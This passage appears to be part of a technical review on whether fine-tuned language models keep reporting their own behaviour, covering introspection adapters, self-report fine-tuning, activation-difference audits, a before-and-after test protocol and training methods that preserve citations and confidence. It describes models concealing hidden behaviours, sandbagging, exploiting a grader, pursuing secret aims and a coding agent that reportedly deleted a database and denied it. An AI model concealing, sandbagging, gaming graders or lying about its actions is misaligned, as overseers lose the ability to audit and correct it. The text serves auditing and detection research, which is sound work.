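If a model can't or won't describe what it has learned, a developer can add a second adapter trained to bring out the description. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, built one for Llama-3.3-70B. They first made several hundred copies of the model and trained a known behaviour into each, such as playing down fire risks or adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained one shared adapter across the copies. With the shared adapter attached, copy i has the weights

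M + Δᵢ + A

where M is the original model, Δᵢ is the frozen adapter that holds the behaviour and A is the introspection adapter. Training adjusts A so that each copy describes its own behaviour in reply to a general question. The question and A are the same for every copy, so only Δᵢ indicates which description is right, and A has to learn to make use of it.

A second stage of training discouraged invented reports. It trained the adapter to prefer an accurate description over one that was less accurate or about an unrelated behaviour.

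#### Results on models trained to keep quiet

AuditBench is a set of 56 models, each with a hidden behaviour and further training not to admit it. In its standard test, an AI agent investigates a model, makes ten guesses about the behaviour, and succeeds if any guess is right. Agents that could use the introspection adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The success rate is a poor measure of false alarms, because an agent that makes nine wrong guesses and one right one still succeeds.

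With the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 models described their hidden behaviour correctly at least once. The training not to admit the behaviour had therefore suppressed these reports without erasing the information behind them. Shenoy and colleagues also think the adapter brings out an ability the models already have. In their tests on Qwen3-14B, a rank-1 adapter in one layer achieved 69% of a full adapter's performance. As with a probe, though, success with the adapter doesn't show that the model would have used the information without it.

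The adapter was less effective at revealing the reason behind a set of behaviours. One model had learned dozens of habits that exploit flaws in an automated grader. It reported 16 of 52 habits with the adapter and 2 without it, but never reported trying to please the grader.

The adapter also reported new behaviours better than old ones. For two AuditBench behaviours, it correctly described the behaviour in 22–26% of replies when the behaviour was added after the adapter was trained, but in only 8–10% when the model had it from the start. This is useful for narrow fine-tuning, where an operator mainly wants to know what has changed.

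#### False alarms

Shenoy and colleagues say that introspection adapters have a high false-positive rate. The adapter tends to report behaviours used in its training even on models that don't have them. In one test, it described *sandbagging* (deliberately underperforming) in 33.0% of replies from two models that did it and in 15.8% of replies from similar models that did not.

A model that sandbags is therefore about twice as likely to report sandbagging as one that doesn't. How much an auditor should believe such a report depends on how common sandbagging is. If one model in 20 sandbagged, 1,000 replies spread evenly over the models would include about 17 true reports and 150 false ones, so only about one report in ten would be right. Such a report can help an auditor decide what to test next, but it would be a bad reason to reject a model.

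### Safety changes that nobody planned

Introspection adapters learn from behaviours that researchers deliberately trained into models. Organisations are more likely to worry about changes they never intended, such as a customer-service model that has become more likely to help with fraud. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B that other people had published. They measured how each version and its original model responded to 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, from cyberattacks to copyright infringement.

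They then asked each tuned model whether it had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. A random guess would be right 33.3% of the time.

| Model and test | Always giving the commonest answer | Tuned model asked directly | Probe | Introspection adapter | Revised adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, new models | 64.6 | 12.9 | 66.4 | 71.6 | 72.6 |
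| Qwen3, new categories | 43.7 | 26.7 | 64.8 | 62.1 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3, both new | 48.4 | 22.3 | 45.0 | 47.0 | 56.3 |
| Gemma3, new models | 53.7 | 29.4 | 50.9 | 52.7 | 60.6 |
| Gemma3, new categories | 45.0 | 23.2 | 64.7 | 60.9 | 61.2 |
| Gemma3, both new | 51.0 | 31.8 | 47.1 | 43.6 | 51.9 |

When asked directly, the tuned models were less accurate than guessing in every test. They may have had a mistaken view of the change, or they may have always given the same reassuring answer, which would score badly wherever it was rarely correct. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations.

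A standard introspection adapter adds an adjustment to each layer, calculated from the layer's input. The revised adapter instead receives two separate inputs, the output of the original weights and the change made by fine-tuning, so it can compare them directly. It was more accurate than the standard adapter in all six tests.

On new models with new kinds of problems, the most useful case for an operator, the revised adapter beat always giving the most common answer by 8 points for Qwen3 and by only 1 point for Gemma3. The tests on new models also used only about a tenth of the 213 models. Simple probes did nearly as well as the adapters in several tests and better in one, and Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't establish a clear practical advantage for the adapters.

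A model with an adapter can also describe the change in writing, which a probe can't do. Another model graded these descriptions as much better with an adapter than without one in all six tests, though weaker for new categories.

These results don't isolate the effect of answer-only fine-tuning, because the published models were trained on many kinds of data. They also don't show that fine-tuning made self-reports worse, because the original models had no change from fine-tuning to describe.

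### Building the adapter from a model's own data

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that a shared introspection adapter can fail completely on a particular model. They tested it on seven versions of Qwen3-14B with hidden behaviours and one control version. Most of the behaviours appeared only after a trigger. Kutsyk and Zieliński cite earlier work by Atticus Wang and colleagues, who found that models are much worse at describing such behaviours. Narrowly tuned models may have the same difficulty, because a habit learned from contracts may appear only when the prompt contains a contract.

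The shared adapter's results were hard to predict. It reported the behaviour correctly on every test question for a model that slipped French phrases into its replies, but on none for a model that switched to French entirely. Where it failed, it still answered confidently. For the model that switched to French, and for another that turned statements into requests for cooperation, at least 99% of the adapter's replies described a distinctive behaviour other than the target.

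Kutsyk and Zieliński's alternative is a separate adapter for each model, built from that model's own fine-tuning data. They record the model's activations on its training prompts and on ordinary prompts, and subtract the average of the second from the average of the first. The difference is a direction v, which should represent what the model learned to do. They then train the adapter on general questions about the model's behaviour, with the loss

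L = L_text + L_behaviour + 10 · L_stable

L_text keeps the replies fluent. L_behaviour penalises the model if the cosine similarity between its activations and v is below 0.2 while it answers, to keep the learned behaviour active during the self-report. Without L_stable, the model may perform the behaviour instead of describing it, for example by answering in French without saying so.

#### How much better the reports were

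The researchers asked 100 questions five times each and counted a question as a hit if any of the five replies described the right behaviour. The new method had an average hit rate of 0.66, compared with 0.39 for the shared adapter. Both rates overstate how often a single reply would be right. If each reply independently had a one-in-five chance of being right, the hit rate would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67.

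Invented behaviours fell from 59% to 29% of replies. When six independent raters checked samples of the labels, the reduction was somewhat smaller, by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7. An auditor would still have to discard many false reports.

The reports seemed to depend on the model and not only on its training data. The researchers built an adapter at five points during the training of the model that switched to French. The hit rate was at most 0.08 at the two points before the model had properly learned to switch, and it rose above 0.50 once the model had mostly learned to. The training data were the same throughout.

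This method might produce a true but unhelpful report for the contract model. The model's training prompts differ from ordinary prompts most clearly in that they contain contracts, so the adapter's report might include only the fact that the model classifies contract clauses.

### Training a model to admit mistakes

Self-reports can also concern a particular action. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) describes how Replit's coding agent reportedly deleted a live company database and then denied it when the user asked. A model in this position may have the relevant information in its conversation, so the problem is whether it answers honestly.

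Their method, *self-report fine-tuning*, uses 385 school-level questions. Each appears twice in the training data, once with a right answer from the assistant and once with a wrong one. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies truthfully. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on these 770 short conversations.

The researchers tested the tuned model on much longer tasks where the prompt gave the model an aim and told it to keep that aim secret. In one, the model had to book flights for a group of visitors while secretly choosing only American Airlines, even though its flights cost far more. After each task, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden aim. The original GPT-4.1 never admitted to one, for an F1 of 0. The tuned model almost always did, with an F1 of 0.98, and it claimed a hidden aim in at most 1% of tasks where it had none. Further questions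 brought out between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

This is a large change in honesty from very little data, and the training examples had nothing to do with secret aims. However, the aims were written in the prompt, so the model only had to repeat what it could read. The experiment doesn't show that the method would reveal a tendency learned through fine-tuning, or a mistake the model hasn't noticed. The model was also less willing to describe its behaviour as harmful than to admit a hidden aim, and it denied or refused more often when the questioning didn't begin with a multiple-choice question.

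Half of the training conversations in this method teach the model to give a wrong answer, which is a drawback if the model must be accurate. Li and colleagues did this so that the model would learn to admit its own mistakes. OpenAI's training service lets a developer mask chosen replies. Masking the wrong answers might protect accuracy, but the admissions might then carry over less well to the model's own mistakes.

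#### When the training changes the behaviour

Training a model to describe its behaviour can also change that behaviour, making the description out of date. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of how often each had behaved in certain ways. The models learned to predict the recorded behaviour, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their new self-reports partly described their behaviour before training. Their improved predictions also didn't carry over broadly to other behaviours. This problem of changed behaviour did not appear in Li and colleagues' tests of self-report fine-tuning, where the tuned model completed its secret aims about as often as the original did.

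### Whether admissions survive later training on answers

The experiments in this section don't show whether a model that readily admits mistakes would still do so after an organisation fine-tuned it on verdicts alone, because they either train the model to report after all its other training or attach a reporting adapter to a finished model. They also measure only requested reports, so they don't test whether a narrowly tuned model still volunteers a warning, for instance that a contract seems to be missing a page.

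Fine-tuning is probably more likely to suppress a warning the model volunteers than an admission it makes when asked later. Training on bare verdicts directly penalises a warning that would follow the verdict, just as it penalises citing evidence. The training data contain no later questions, so admissions made in reply to them should be safer. They could still become less common if the habit of giving short, definite answers spreads to other prompts.

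The closest measured case is the medical system *MedAgent-R1*, whose citations became less reliable once training rewarded only correct answers. That case involved reinforcement learning and citations rather than self-reports, so it only suggests that later training can undo a reporting habit. A direct test would fine-tune a model to report its own mistakes, train it further on verdicts, and then ask it about mistakes in those verdicts.

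## How to detect a loss of reporting

A developer can detect most losses of reporting by giving the original and tuned models the same prompts and comparing their reports as well as their answers. The comparison is easy to get wrong because short and long replies fail in different ways. A drop in reporting also doesn't show whether the answer-only targets caused it or whether the model has lost the underlying ability.

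### A before-and-after test

The company that tunes a model on contract verdicts could run the test as follows.

1. *Choose the test cases before training.* Most should be new contracts of the kind the model will meet in use, and some should come from unrelated tasks, to show how far any side effect spreads.
2. *Write three versions of each prompt.* The deployment prompt is what users will send. The requesting prompt adds an explicit request for the report and changes nothing else. The training prompt repeats the exact wording used in training.
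3. *Train a control.* This is a second copy of the original model, tuned on the same inputs with the same settings, but with full reports in its targets.
4. *Run all three models on every version.* They need the same decoding settings and the same token limit. The company saves each full reply, its length, and whether the model ended it or ran out of room.
5. *Score every reply,* including those with no report.
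6. *Compare the models case by case,* not only by their averages.
7. *Repeat the training* with at least one other random seed.

The choice of test cases matters most when the effect is small. Twist and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on two different samples of 256 mathematics problems, and the share of valid traces fell by 38.3 percentage points on one and 34.0 on the other. On two samples of programming tasks, it fell by 2.0 and 4.7 points. Samples of this size are enough to detect a large drop but give only a rough estimate of a small one.

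Testing with all three prompts helps distinguish different kinds of loss. If the report disappears only under the training prompt, the model has probably tied its short format to that wording. If the report also disappears under the deployment prompt, and the original model did report there, default reporting has changed. If it is missing even under the requesting prompt, the operator can't get it back simply by asking. A company that deploys the model with its training prompt has only two prompts to compare.

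Nayakanti and colleagues propose a similar test as future work, running each tuned model under both the verdict-only prompt and the longer one to measure how much of its citing depends on being asked. A neutral deployment prompt would be a better test than the verdict-only prompt, which doesn't allow a citation.

#### What the control adds

Any fine-tuning can disturb a model, whatever its targets contain. Suppose the original model gives a valid report in 285 of 300 cases, the answer-only model in 264, and the control, which was trained on full reports, in 279. The answer-only model lost 21 reports. About 6 of these would probably have been lost after training on full reports too, which leaves about 15 to attribute to the answer-only targets.

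A test without a control can be misleading. Olmo-3-7B lost many of its mathematics traces after training on targets without traces, but it lost even more after training on a teacher's traces. Without the second result, the lack of traces in the targets would have seemed the obvious cause of the loss.

The control can also end up better than the original, because it is trained to report. If the original and the answer-only model both give 285 valid reports and the control gives 295, training on answers alone has failed to produce the control's improvement but hasn't caused a loss. The company therefore needs to compare the answer-only model with both the original and the control.

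The rejection-sampling model in the contract experiment is nearly a control, but its training left out the 253 hardest cases, and 153 of these concerned three of the 17 statements. On those three, the answer-only model's verdicts were 21 points more accurate than the rejection-sampling model's, compared with 8 points on the other 14. Leaving the same cases out of both training sets would give a cleaner control. The two copies would still learn from different amounts of text, since full reports are much longer than verdicts, and poor reports in the control's targets could teach it to report badly.

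### What to count for each report

A report can be absent, present but unreadable to the scoring program, or readable but wrong. These failures need separate counts because they have different remedies.

| Report | Present | Readable | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence citation | The reply quotes or points to a passage | The program can extract the quotation or pointer | The passage is in the source and supports the answer |
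| Rationale | The reply gives a reason as well as an answer | The reason is complete and separate from the answer | The reason is sound, and changing it changes the answer |
| Reasoning trace | There is text after the opening marker | The trace closes and an answer follows | As for a rationale |
| Stated confidence | The reply contains a number or phrase for certainty | It fits the requested scale | It is calibrated and ranks right answers above wrong ones |
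| Admission of ignorance | The reply says that the model doesn't know or can't tell | The program can distinguish this from an answer or another kind of refusal | It is common on unanswerable questions and rare on answerable ones |
| Self-report | The reply makes a claim about the model | The claim is specific enough to check | It matches measured behaviour |

A model should not admit ignorance on a question it can answer, so a raw count of admissions means little. A raw count of citations in the contract task also means little, because a "not mentioned" verdict should have no citation. The company should decide in advance which cases call for a report.

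#### Token limits and unreadable replies

A token limit cuts off long replies, so it can make a model that has stopped explaining itself look better than one that still explains. In an early release of the contract experiment, the original model had a limit of 700 tokens and the tuned model 900, and 62 of the original model's replies reached the lower limit. When Nayakanti and colleagues reran the original model at 900 tokens, the measured gain in evidence F1 from rejection sampling rose from 0.059 to 0.062. The correction was small, but it could be much larger for a model that writes long traces.

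Equal limits don't remove the problem entirely. The answer-only model gave a readable verdict in every test case, but the original model gave none in 25 cases and the rejection-sampling model gave none in 39. Counting these replies as errors makes sense from a user's point of view, because the user gets no verdict, but it mixes poor judgement with failure to finish. On the 2,052 cases in which the rejection-sampling model gave a readable verdict, the accuracy gap between the two tuned models was 8.5 points, compared with 9.9 across all cases.

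It also matters whether an unfinished reply reached the token limit or the model stopped by itself. Twist and colleagues checked this for Olmo-3-7B after training without a trace block. On chemistry, 41.8% of its replies had an unfinished trace, and nearly all of those had reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens. On mathematics, 55.1% had an unfinished trace, but only 0.4% of all replies had reached the limit. A higher limit might let some of the chemistry traces finish, but almost none of the mathematics ones.

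The scoring program can also introduce errors, especially if someone wrote it for the original model's format. Twist and colleagues checked their program by labelling 100 outputs by hand, and its labels matched theirs on all 100. Even if those outputs were a random sample, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. Errors do limited harm if their rate is the same before and after tuning, but a rise after tuning could look like a loss of reporting, so the hand check should include replies from both the original and tuned models.

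#### Scoring only the reports that remain

A developer who measures accuracy only among the reports a model still gives can mistake a loss for an improvement. Suppose that, across 300 cases, the original model gives 285 valid citations, 228 of which support its verdicts, and the tuned model gives 264, 220 of which do. Accuracy among the citations rises from 80% to 83%, but the share of all cases with a supporting citation falls from 76% to 73%.

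Comparing only the cases in which both models report doesn't solve this, because which cases remain depends partly on when the tuned model reports. Nayakanti and colleagues warn about this in their own comparison of 1,037 cases in which three models all quoted a locatable passage. The comparison excludes cases in which the rejection-sampling model wrongly switched to "not mentioned" and cited nothing. This subset can show whether the remaining quotations are good, but the main result should cover every case that calls for a report.

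Tracking individual problems across checkpoints can help explain high accuracy among the surviving traces. Over the last five checkpoints that Twist and colleagues examined, Qwen3-8B continued to lose traces on mathematics, and the number of problems with both a valid trace and a correct answer fell from 162 to 152. About 147 of the final 152 had already been in the group at the first of those five checkpoints. The high accuracy therefore came from a stable set of problems, which may have been the easier ones.

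### A worked example of the paired test

Suppose the company asks for evidence in 300 contract cases and gets these invented results.

| | Valid after tuning | Not valid after tuning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid before tuning | 258 | 27 | 285 |
| Not valid before tuning | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Total | 264 | 36 | 300 |

The share of valid reports has fallen from 95% to 88%. With b reports lost, c gained and N cases, the fall is

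(b − c)/N = (27 − 6)/300 = 0.07

or 7 percentage points. An approximate 95% interval is

(b − c)/N ± 1.96 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/N)/N

The square root is √(33 − 441/300) = 5.62, so the margin is 1.96 × 5.62/300, or about 3.7 points, and the interval runs from 3.3 to 10.7 points. Treating the two sets of replies as unrelated samples would widen the interval to 2.6–11.4 points. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a study of a Yiddish language model, explains that pairing controls for each item's difficulty.

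The exact McNemar test uses only the 33 cases in which the models differ. If tuning had no overall effect on validity, each of these would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a coin. The chance of 6 or fewer heads in 33 tosses, doubled to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, is

p = 2 · Σₖ₌₀⁶ C(33, k)/2³³ ≈ 0.0003

where C(33, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from 33. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if tuning had made no difference.

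The test excludes the other 267 cases because they don't favour either model. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), for example, a new method fixes 8 errors and introduces 1 across 20 cases. The gain is 35 points, but it rests on only 9 cases, and the same calculation gives p = 0.04. The 7-point fall in the contract example is smaller but much better supported.

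*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends a one-sided version of the test for detecting degradation. This version doesn't double the probability, so it would give about 0.00016 here. It suits a developer who decided beforehand to look only for losses. The two-sided test is safer because reports can also improve after tuning, as the contract citations did.

#### What the p-value leaves out

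The test treats the 300 cases as independent, but a contract dataset may contain 17 statements about each contract. If one long contract makes the model drop its citations, all 17 cases may fail together. The company can allow for this by repeatedly drawing whole contracts at random and recalculating the fall each time. Nayakanti and colleagues found that this hardly changed the intervals for verdict accuracy. It might change the intervals for citations more, since a contract's length or layout can affect every quotation from it.

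The test also covers only one training run. Twist and colleagues compared pairs of runs for 24 combinations of model, training method and dataset, and the final share of valid traces differed by up to 6.6 points within a pair. Much of a 7-point fall in a single run could therefore be due to the random seed, even if the p-value is very small.

A large p-value is also not evidence that reporting has survived. If the company had lost 14 reports and gained 6, p would be 0.12, but the confidence interval would run from a gain of 0.2 points to a loss of 5.6. If a 5-point loss would be unacceptable, the company needs more cases before it can rule one out. It should also expect some false alarms when it tests several kinds of report under three prompts. To allow for these, it can divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. With 15 tests the threshold becomes 0.0033, and the p-value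 in the original example is still well below that.

The averages also hide losses in answers. Answer-only fine-tuning corrected 359 of the original model's wrong contract verdicts but made 48 of its correct ones wrong. Someone who relies on the model for one kind of clause may care more about the 48 new errors than the 359 corrections.

### Testing whether a lost report is suppressed or erased

Once the company has found a loss, it can look for the cause with the three tests introduced earlier: changing the prompt, retraining briefly and training a probe. If a changed prompt restores accurate reports, the model still has the ability. If no prompt does, the prompts may be at fault, so the company should also check that they work on the original model.

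#### Brief retraining

Fast recovery is evidence of suppression only if a model that never had the behaviour learns it more slowly under the same retraining. If the tuned model reaches 90% accurate reports after 40 steps and the comparison model needs 400, the tuned model must have kept something useful, so suppression is more likely than erasure. If both need 40 steps, the skill is easy to learn and the result can't distinguish suppression from erasure. If both need 400, the tuned model has probably lost most of its advantage.

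The rapid recovery that Shi, Wang and colleagues found in their HotpotQA model is not good evidence of suppression without this comparison.

A suitable comparison model can be hard to find. A base model that has never learned to act as an assistant may work for testing admissions of ignorance, but it is poorly suited to testing quotations, which are common in ordinary training text. One substitute is to teach the original model an unfamiliar report format of similar difficulty and count the training steps it needs, though this comparison is only rough. The company should also run the test on a spare copy, because retraining can worsen the model's performance on its task. Full retraining on "I don't know" data reduced the HotpotQA model's accuracy from 30.7% to 27.1%.

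#### What a probe can and can't establish

A failed probe is only weak evidence that fine-tuning erased the information, because the information may be in another layer or in a form that a simple classifier can't detect.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it, because a probe trained on labelled examples can combine parts of the activations in ways the model never does. For example, it might predict which contracts contain a relevant clause from their length or subject. Comparing the probe with a classifier that is given only such surface features, and with a probe trained on shuffled labels, helps to rule this out.

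To test whether a model's reports depend on information in its activations, a researcher has to intervene by removing or changing that information and checking whether the reports change. If they do, and an equally large change to the activations in an unrelated direction has no such effect, the model was probably using the information. If they don't, the model may not be using it, or there may be another copy elsewhere in the model.

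Comparing the results of these tests matters most when they conflict. If a probe works but no prompt restores accurate reports and retraining is slow, the model may still recognise the relevant clause but have lost the ability to quote it. Calling this suppression would be misleading, because the operator would have to teach the model that skill again.

### What activation differences reveal

Comparing a model's activations before and after tuning can reveal side effects that no one thought to test for. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* with 33 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, each narrowly tuned on material such as false facts, risky financial advice or a word-guessing game. They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through each tuned model and its original, subtracted the original's activations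 in a middle layer from the tuned model's, and averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens.

The differences clearly indicated the subject of the training, even though the text was unrelated to it. When the researchers converted the differences into words, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training. They also magnified a difference and added it back into the tuned model as it wrote. With this change, a model trained to love cats began to write about cat coffee when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

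They then had an AI agent based on GPT-5 work out what each model had learned. With the activation results and five questions to the models, it identified the general aim of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without those results did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The method still worked on ten models when the researchers compared them with the base model from before assistant training, which could help an auditor who doesn't have the exact model the fine-tuning started from.

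Minder and colleagues also tested whether the tuned models used the difference. Let δ be the average difference and P the operation that picks out the part of an activation lying along it. They replaced each tuned activation h_tuned with

P · h_original + (I − P) · h_tuned

where I leaves an activation unchanged. In two dimensions, if δ points along the first axis, the original activation is (1, 3) and the tuned one is (5, 2), the result is (1, 2). Only the first coordinate reverts to its original value.

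The replacement made all three models tested worse at predicting their own fine-tuning data, so they had been using that part of the activation. Two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests that the difference was a form of overfitting that also affected unrelated prompts. For comparison, the researchers repeated the replacement along differences between the activations of random pairs of tokens, and it had little effect in those two models. They didn't use purely random directions because most of these may have little effect on the model, which would make any real direction look important.

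The method is better at showing where to look for a loss of reporting than at measuring one. If a difference appears on unrelated text, the company's contract training may affect other tasks. But the difference might only bring up words about contracts, which wouldn't show whether the model still cites evidence. None of the 33 models had trained on bare verdicts. A faint difference isn't reassuring either, because mixing ordinary text into the training data made the differences much harder to read, and broad assistant training left little or no trace.

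### Measuring capability alongside safety

A tuned model may fail a test because it can no longer write a sensible reply, and an automatic judge may misinterpret the failure. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues found this in safety tests (*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, 2026). They tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five datasets and gave them 1,840 harmful requests. Models trained on ARC, a dataset of multiple-choice science questions with one-letter answers, often answered harmful requests with a single letter too.

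Training Qwen3-8B on ARC raised its accuracy from 86.4% to 91.0% and the share of its replies judged harmful from 6.8% to 35.8%. The researchers attribute large swings like this to incoherent replies and an unreliable judge, so the increase may not reflect a serious loss of safety. The judge, Llama Guard 3, marked as unsafe many replies that consisted only of a letter, which can't help anyone do harm.

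They recommend reporting *perplexity* with every safety score. Perplexity measures how improbable a reply is under a separate language model, and is the exponential of that model's average cross-entropy loss per token. It tends to be high for an isolated letter and low for fluent prose. It can flag replies that someone should read, but it can't detect an invented citation in a well-written sentence.

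An incoherent reply may be safe when the request is harmful, but it is a failure to report when the request is for evidence. The company should count such a failure as a missing or unreadable report and not send it to a judge for an accuracy score.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also suggest rewriting test questions in the format of the training task. A model that only gives one-word verdicts could choose which of four clauses supports its verdict. This would test whether it can still recognise evidence, but not whether it can find and quote a clause unaided. A new format can also change the behaviour being tested, since other researchers have found that multiple-choice versions of harmful requests can get past a model's refusals.

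They mainly recommend choosing training settings by performance on the task, as a developer would, and then measuring side effects. The choice of checkpoint matters because safety generally got worse in the first one or two passes through the data and then improved. Reporting may follow a different course, so the company should run its final test on the version it intends to deploy. The choice of test also matters, since Llama-3.1-8B tuned on school mathematics ended up safer than the original model on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another.

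### What current guidance covers

Published advice covers parts of this protocol. Twist and colleagues recommend reporting the share of valid traces alongside accuracy whenever someone fine-tunes a reasoning model. Nayakanti and colleagues warn against choosing a model on accuracy alone if reviewers need evidence. Each recommendation comes from a single study and concerns one kind of report.

*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which covers how developers manage reinforcement learning, has the broadest list. Its section on auditing risks discusses lost capabilities, unsafe behaviour, exposure of training data, and how well reasoning traces reveal what influenced a model. On lost capabilities, the survey describes work by Harmon and colleagues that counts newly wrong answers separately from newly right ones, as the paired test does for reports.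 On reasoning traces, it describes a study by Little in which rewarding shorter replies left accuracy largely intact but made models less likely to disclose hints that had influenced their answers.

The survey's four topics don't include evidence citations, stated confidence, admissions of ignorance or self-reports. It is about reinforcement learning, so it doesn't directly address supervised training on bare answers either. A team that used the survey's list to check the contract model would compare verdicts and inspect traces, but could still miss a fall in citations from 95% to 88%.

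## Training choices that preserve reporting

A developer who wants a model to keep reporting its evidence, confidence or rationale can include these reports in the training targets, train them as a separate task, limit how much training changes the model, or repair the reports afterwards. The choice depends partly on which records the developer has. A company that has kept only verdicts can still train stated confidence, because it can use them to check which of the model's answers were right. To train citations directly, it would need a person or another model to supply the quotations.

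### Putting reports into the targets

If every target includes evidence, the model learns to write evidence without being asked. *From Evidence to Judgment* gives an idea of how much the targets need to contain. Its models answer questions from retrieved documents that may conflict. One set of targets held only the final response, either an answer that cited document numbers in its sentences or a fixed refusal phrase. The other put a structured trace before the same kind of response. In the trace, the model labels each document as supporting, partly supporting or irrelevant, then names the kind of conflict between them.

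The table shows results under the forty-word prompt, which mentions neither traces nor the citation format. *Grounding* is the share of claims that cite a suitable supporting document. *Refusal F1* measures how well a model refuses when the documents can't support an answer. The middle row is the last row's scores minus the published gaps.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, refusal F1 / grounding | Qwen2.5-7B, refusal F1 / grounding |
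|---|---|---|
| None | 0.015 / 0.074 | 0.031 / 0.031 |
| Cited answers and refusals | 0.796 / 0.718 | 0.743 / 0.683 |
| The same, with a trace first | 0.934 / 0.857 | 0.881 / 0.837 |

Training on cited answers without any trace produced about four-fifths of the gain in grounding. Adding the trace raised grounding by another 14 to 15 points, but the models trained on it also had 27 or 48 more source examples and separate exercises in labelling documents, so the trace may not account for the whole increase. The trace also made the output about ten times as long. An organisation that only wants citations by default could reasonably start by training on cited answers alone.

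The trace did not reliably lead to more correct answers. The share of responses that adopted the correct answer was higher than in the untuned model in only 7 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, about what chance would produce (p = 0.77). The trained models also refused some questions they could have answered. *From Evidence to Judgment* reports that, under the short prompt, Mistral-7B refused 7.7% of the answerable questions with documents from the web, up from 0.4%, while the other three models refused 3% to 5%.

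#### Listing the doubtful claims

A single confidence score for an answer of several paragraphs gives little indication of which parts are doubtful. *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called UNIT. GPT-4o first splits each training answer into separate factual claims. The developer then uses the model's token probabilities to measure how uncertain it is about each claim, and counts the most uncertain quarter as doubtful. The training target is the original answer, unchanged, followed by a section listing the doubtful claims, so the model learns to add such a list by default.

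The researchers tuned Llama-3.1-8B on different mixtures of long answers, with and without these closing lists, and tested it on biographies and descriptions of obscure subjects. They ignored the lists when they scored the answers, and found no significant change in helpfulness or truthfulness. This does not show that the lists do no harm. In one of the 18 comparisons, 67.6% of claims were true with UNIT and 77.4% without it, although only 171 of that model's training examples had lists.

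UNIT would add little to one-word verdicts, which contain only one claim. It is better suited to the explanations that accompany them.

#### A separate term for evidence in the loss

A developer can also give evidence extra weight in training. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization*, trained models to check facilities against safety regulations. They used *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, which trains a model to favour one of two responses. The rejected response differed from the preferred one in a single detail, such as a pressure limit of 75 megapascals instead of 70. They then added a term for quotations:

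L = L_DPO + 0.5 · L_evidence

L_evidence = −(1/|E|) · Σ log p(quotation | input, document, segment)

where E is the set of marked quotations. The probability of each quotation assumes that the model already has the right document and segment. The term therefore trains the model to reproduce the right words from a passage, but not to find the passage.

For Qwen2.5-7B, evidence F1 was 0.73 with the term and 0.66 without it, and accuracy on the compliance decision was 0.82 with it and 0.80 without it. Results in the main experiments typically varied by about 0.01 between training runs, so the gain in evidence F1 is probably real, but the gain in accuracy is less certain. The version without the term apparently still learned from responses that contained citations, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of training on decisions alone.

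The main cost is annotation, because domain experts had to mark the quotations in real regulations. After training on verdicts alone, the contract model got better at citing evidence when asked, so a company should test its tuned model before paying for annotation.

### Training confidence as a task of its own

Confidence is harder to put into a target than a quotation, because nobody knows the correct confidence for a particular answer. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid this problem with a loss that needs to know only whether the answer was right. The model answers a question and reaches the point where it would write a number from 0 to 100. Let qᵢ be its probability of writing the number i, let N be 100, and let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The *tokenised Brier score* is

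ℓ(q, y) = Σᵢ qᵢ · (y − i/N)²

Suppose the model would write "90" with probability 0.8 and "50" with probability 0.2. If its answer is wrong, the loss is 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.698. If it is right, the loss is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.058.

This loss rewards honest numbers. If answers of a certain kind are right with probability η, the expected loss from always writing i is

η(1 − η) + (η − i/N)²

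The first part doesn't depend on the number, and the second is smallest when i/N is as close as possible to η. With η = 0.7, writing "70" gives an average loss of 0.21, "90" gives 0.25 and "100" gives 0.30. Spreading probability over several numbers gives a weighted average of their losses, which can't be lower than the loss for the best single number.

Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA and tested them on that dataset and four others. Averaged over the five datasets, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral-8B and from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen2.5-7B. A sound loss does not guarantee a low ECE, since Qwen's was still 0.421 on HotpotQA, its training dataset.

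The contract company already has the data this method needs, because its recorded verdicts show whether the model's verdicts are right. It should use contracts that it left out of the verdict training, because a tuned model may be right about nearly every contract it has trained on and would then learn to write "100" every time. The company would also need access to the model's token probabilities and control over the loss, which probably means using an open-weight model.

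#### Confidence written as ordinary text

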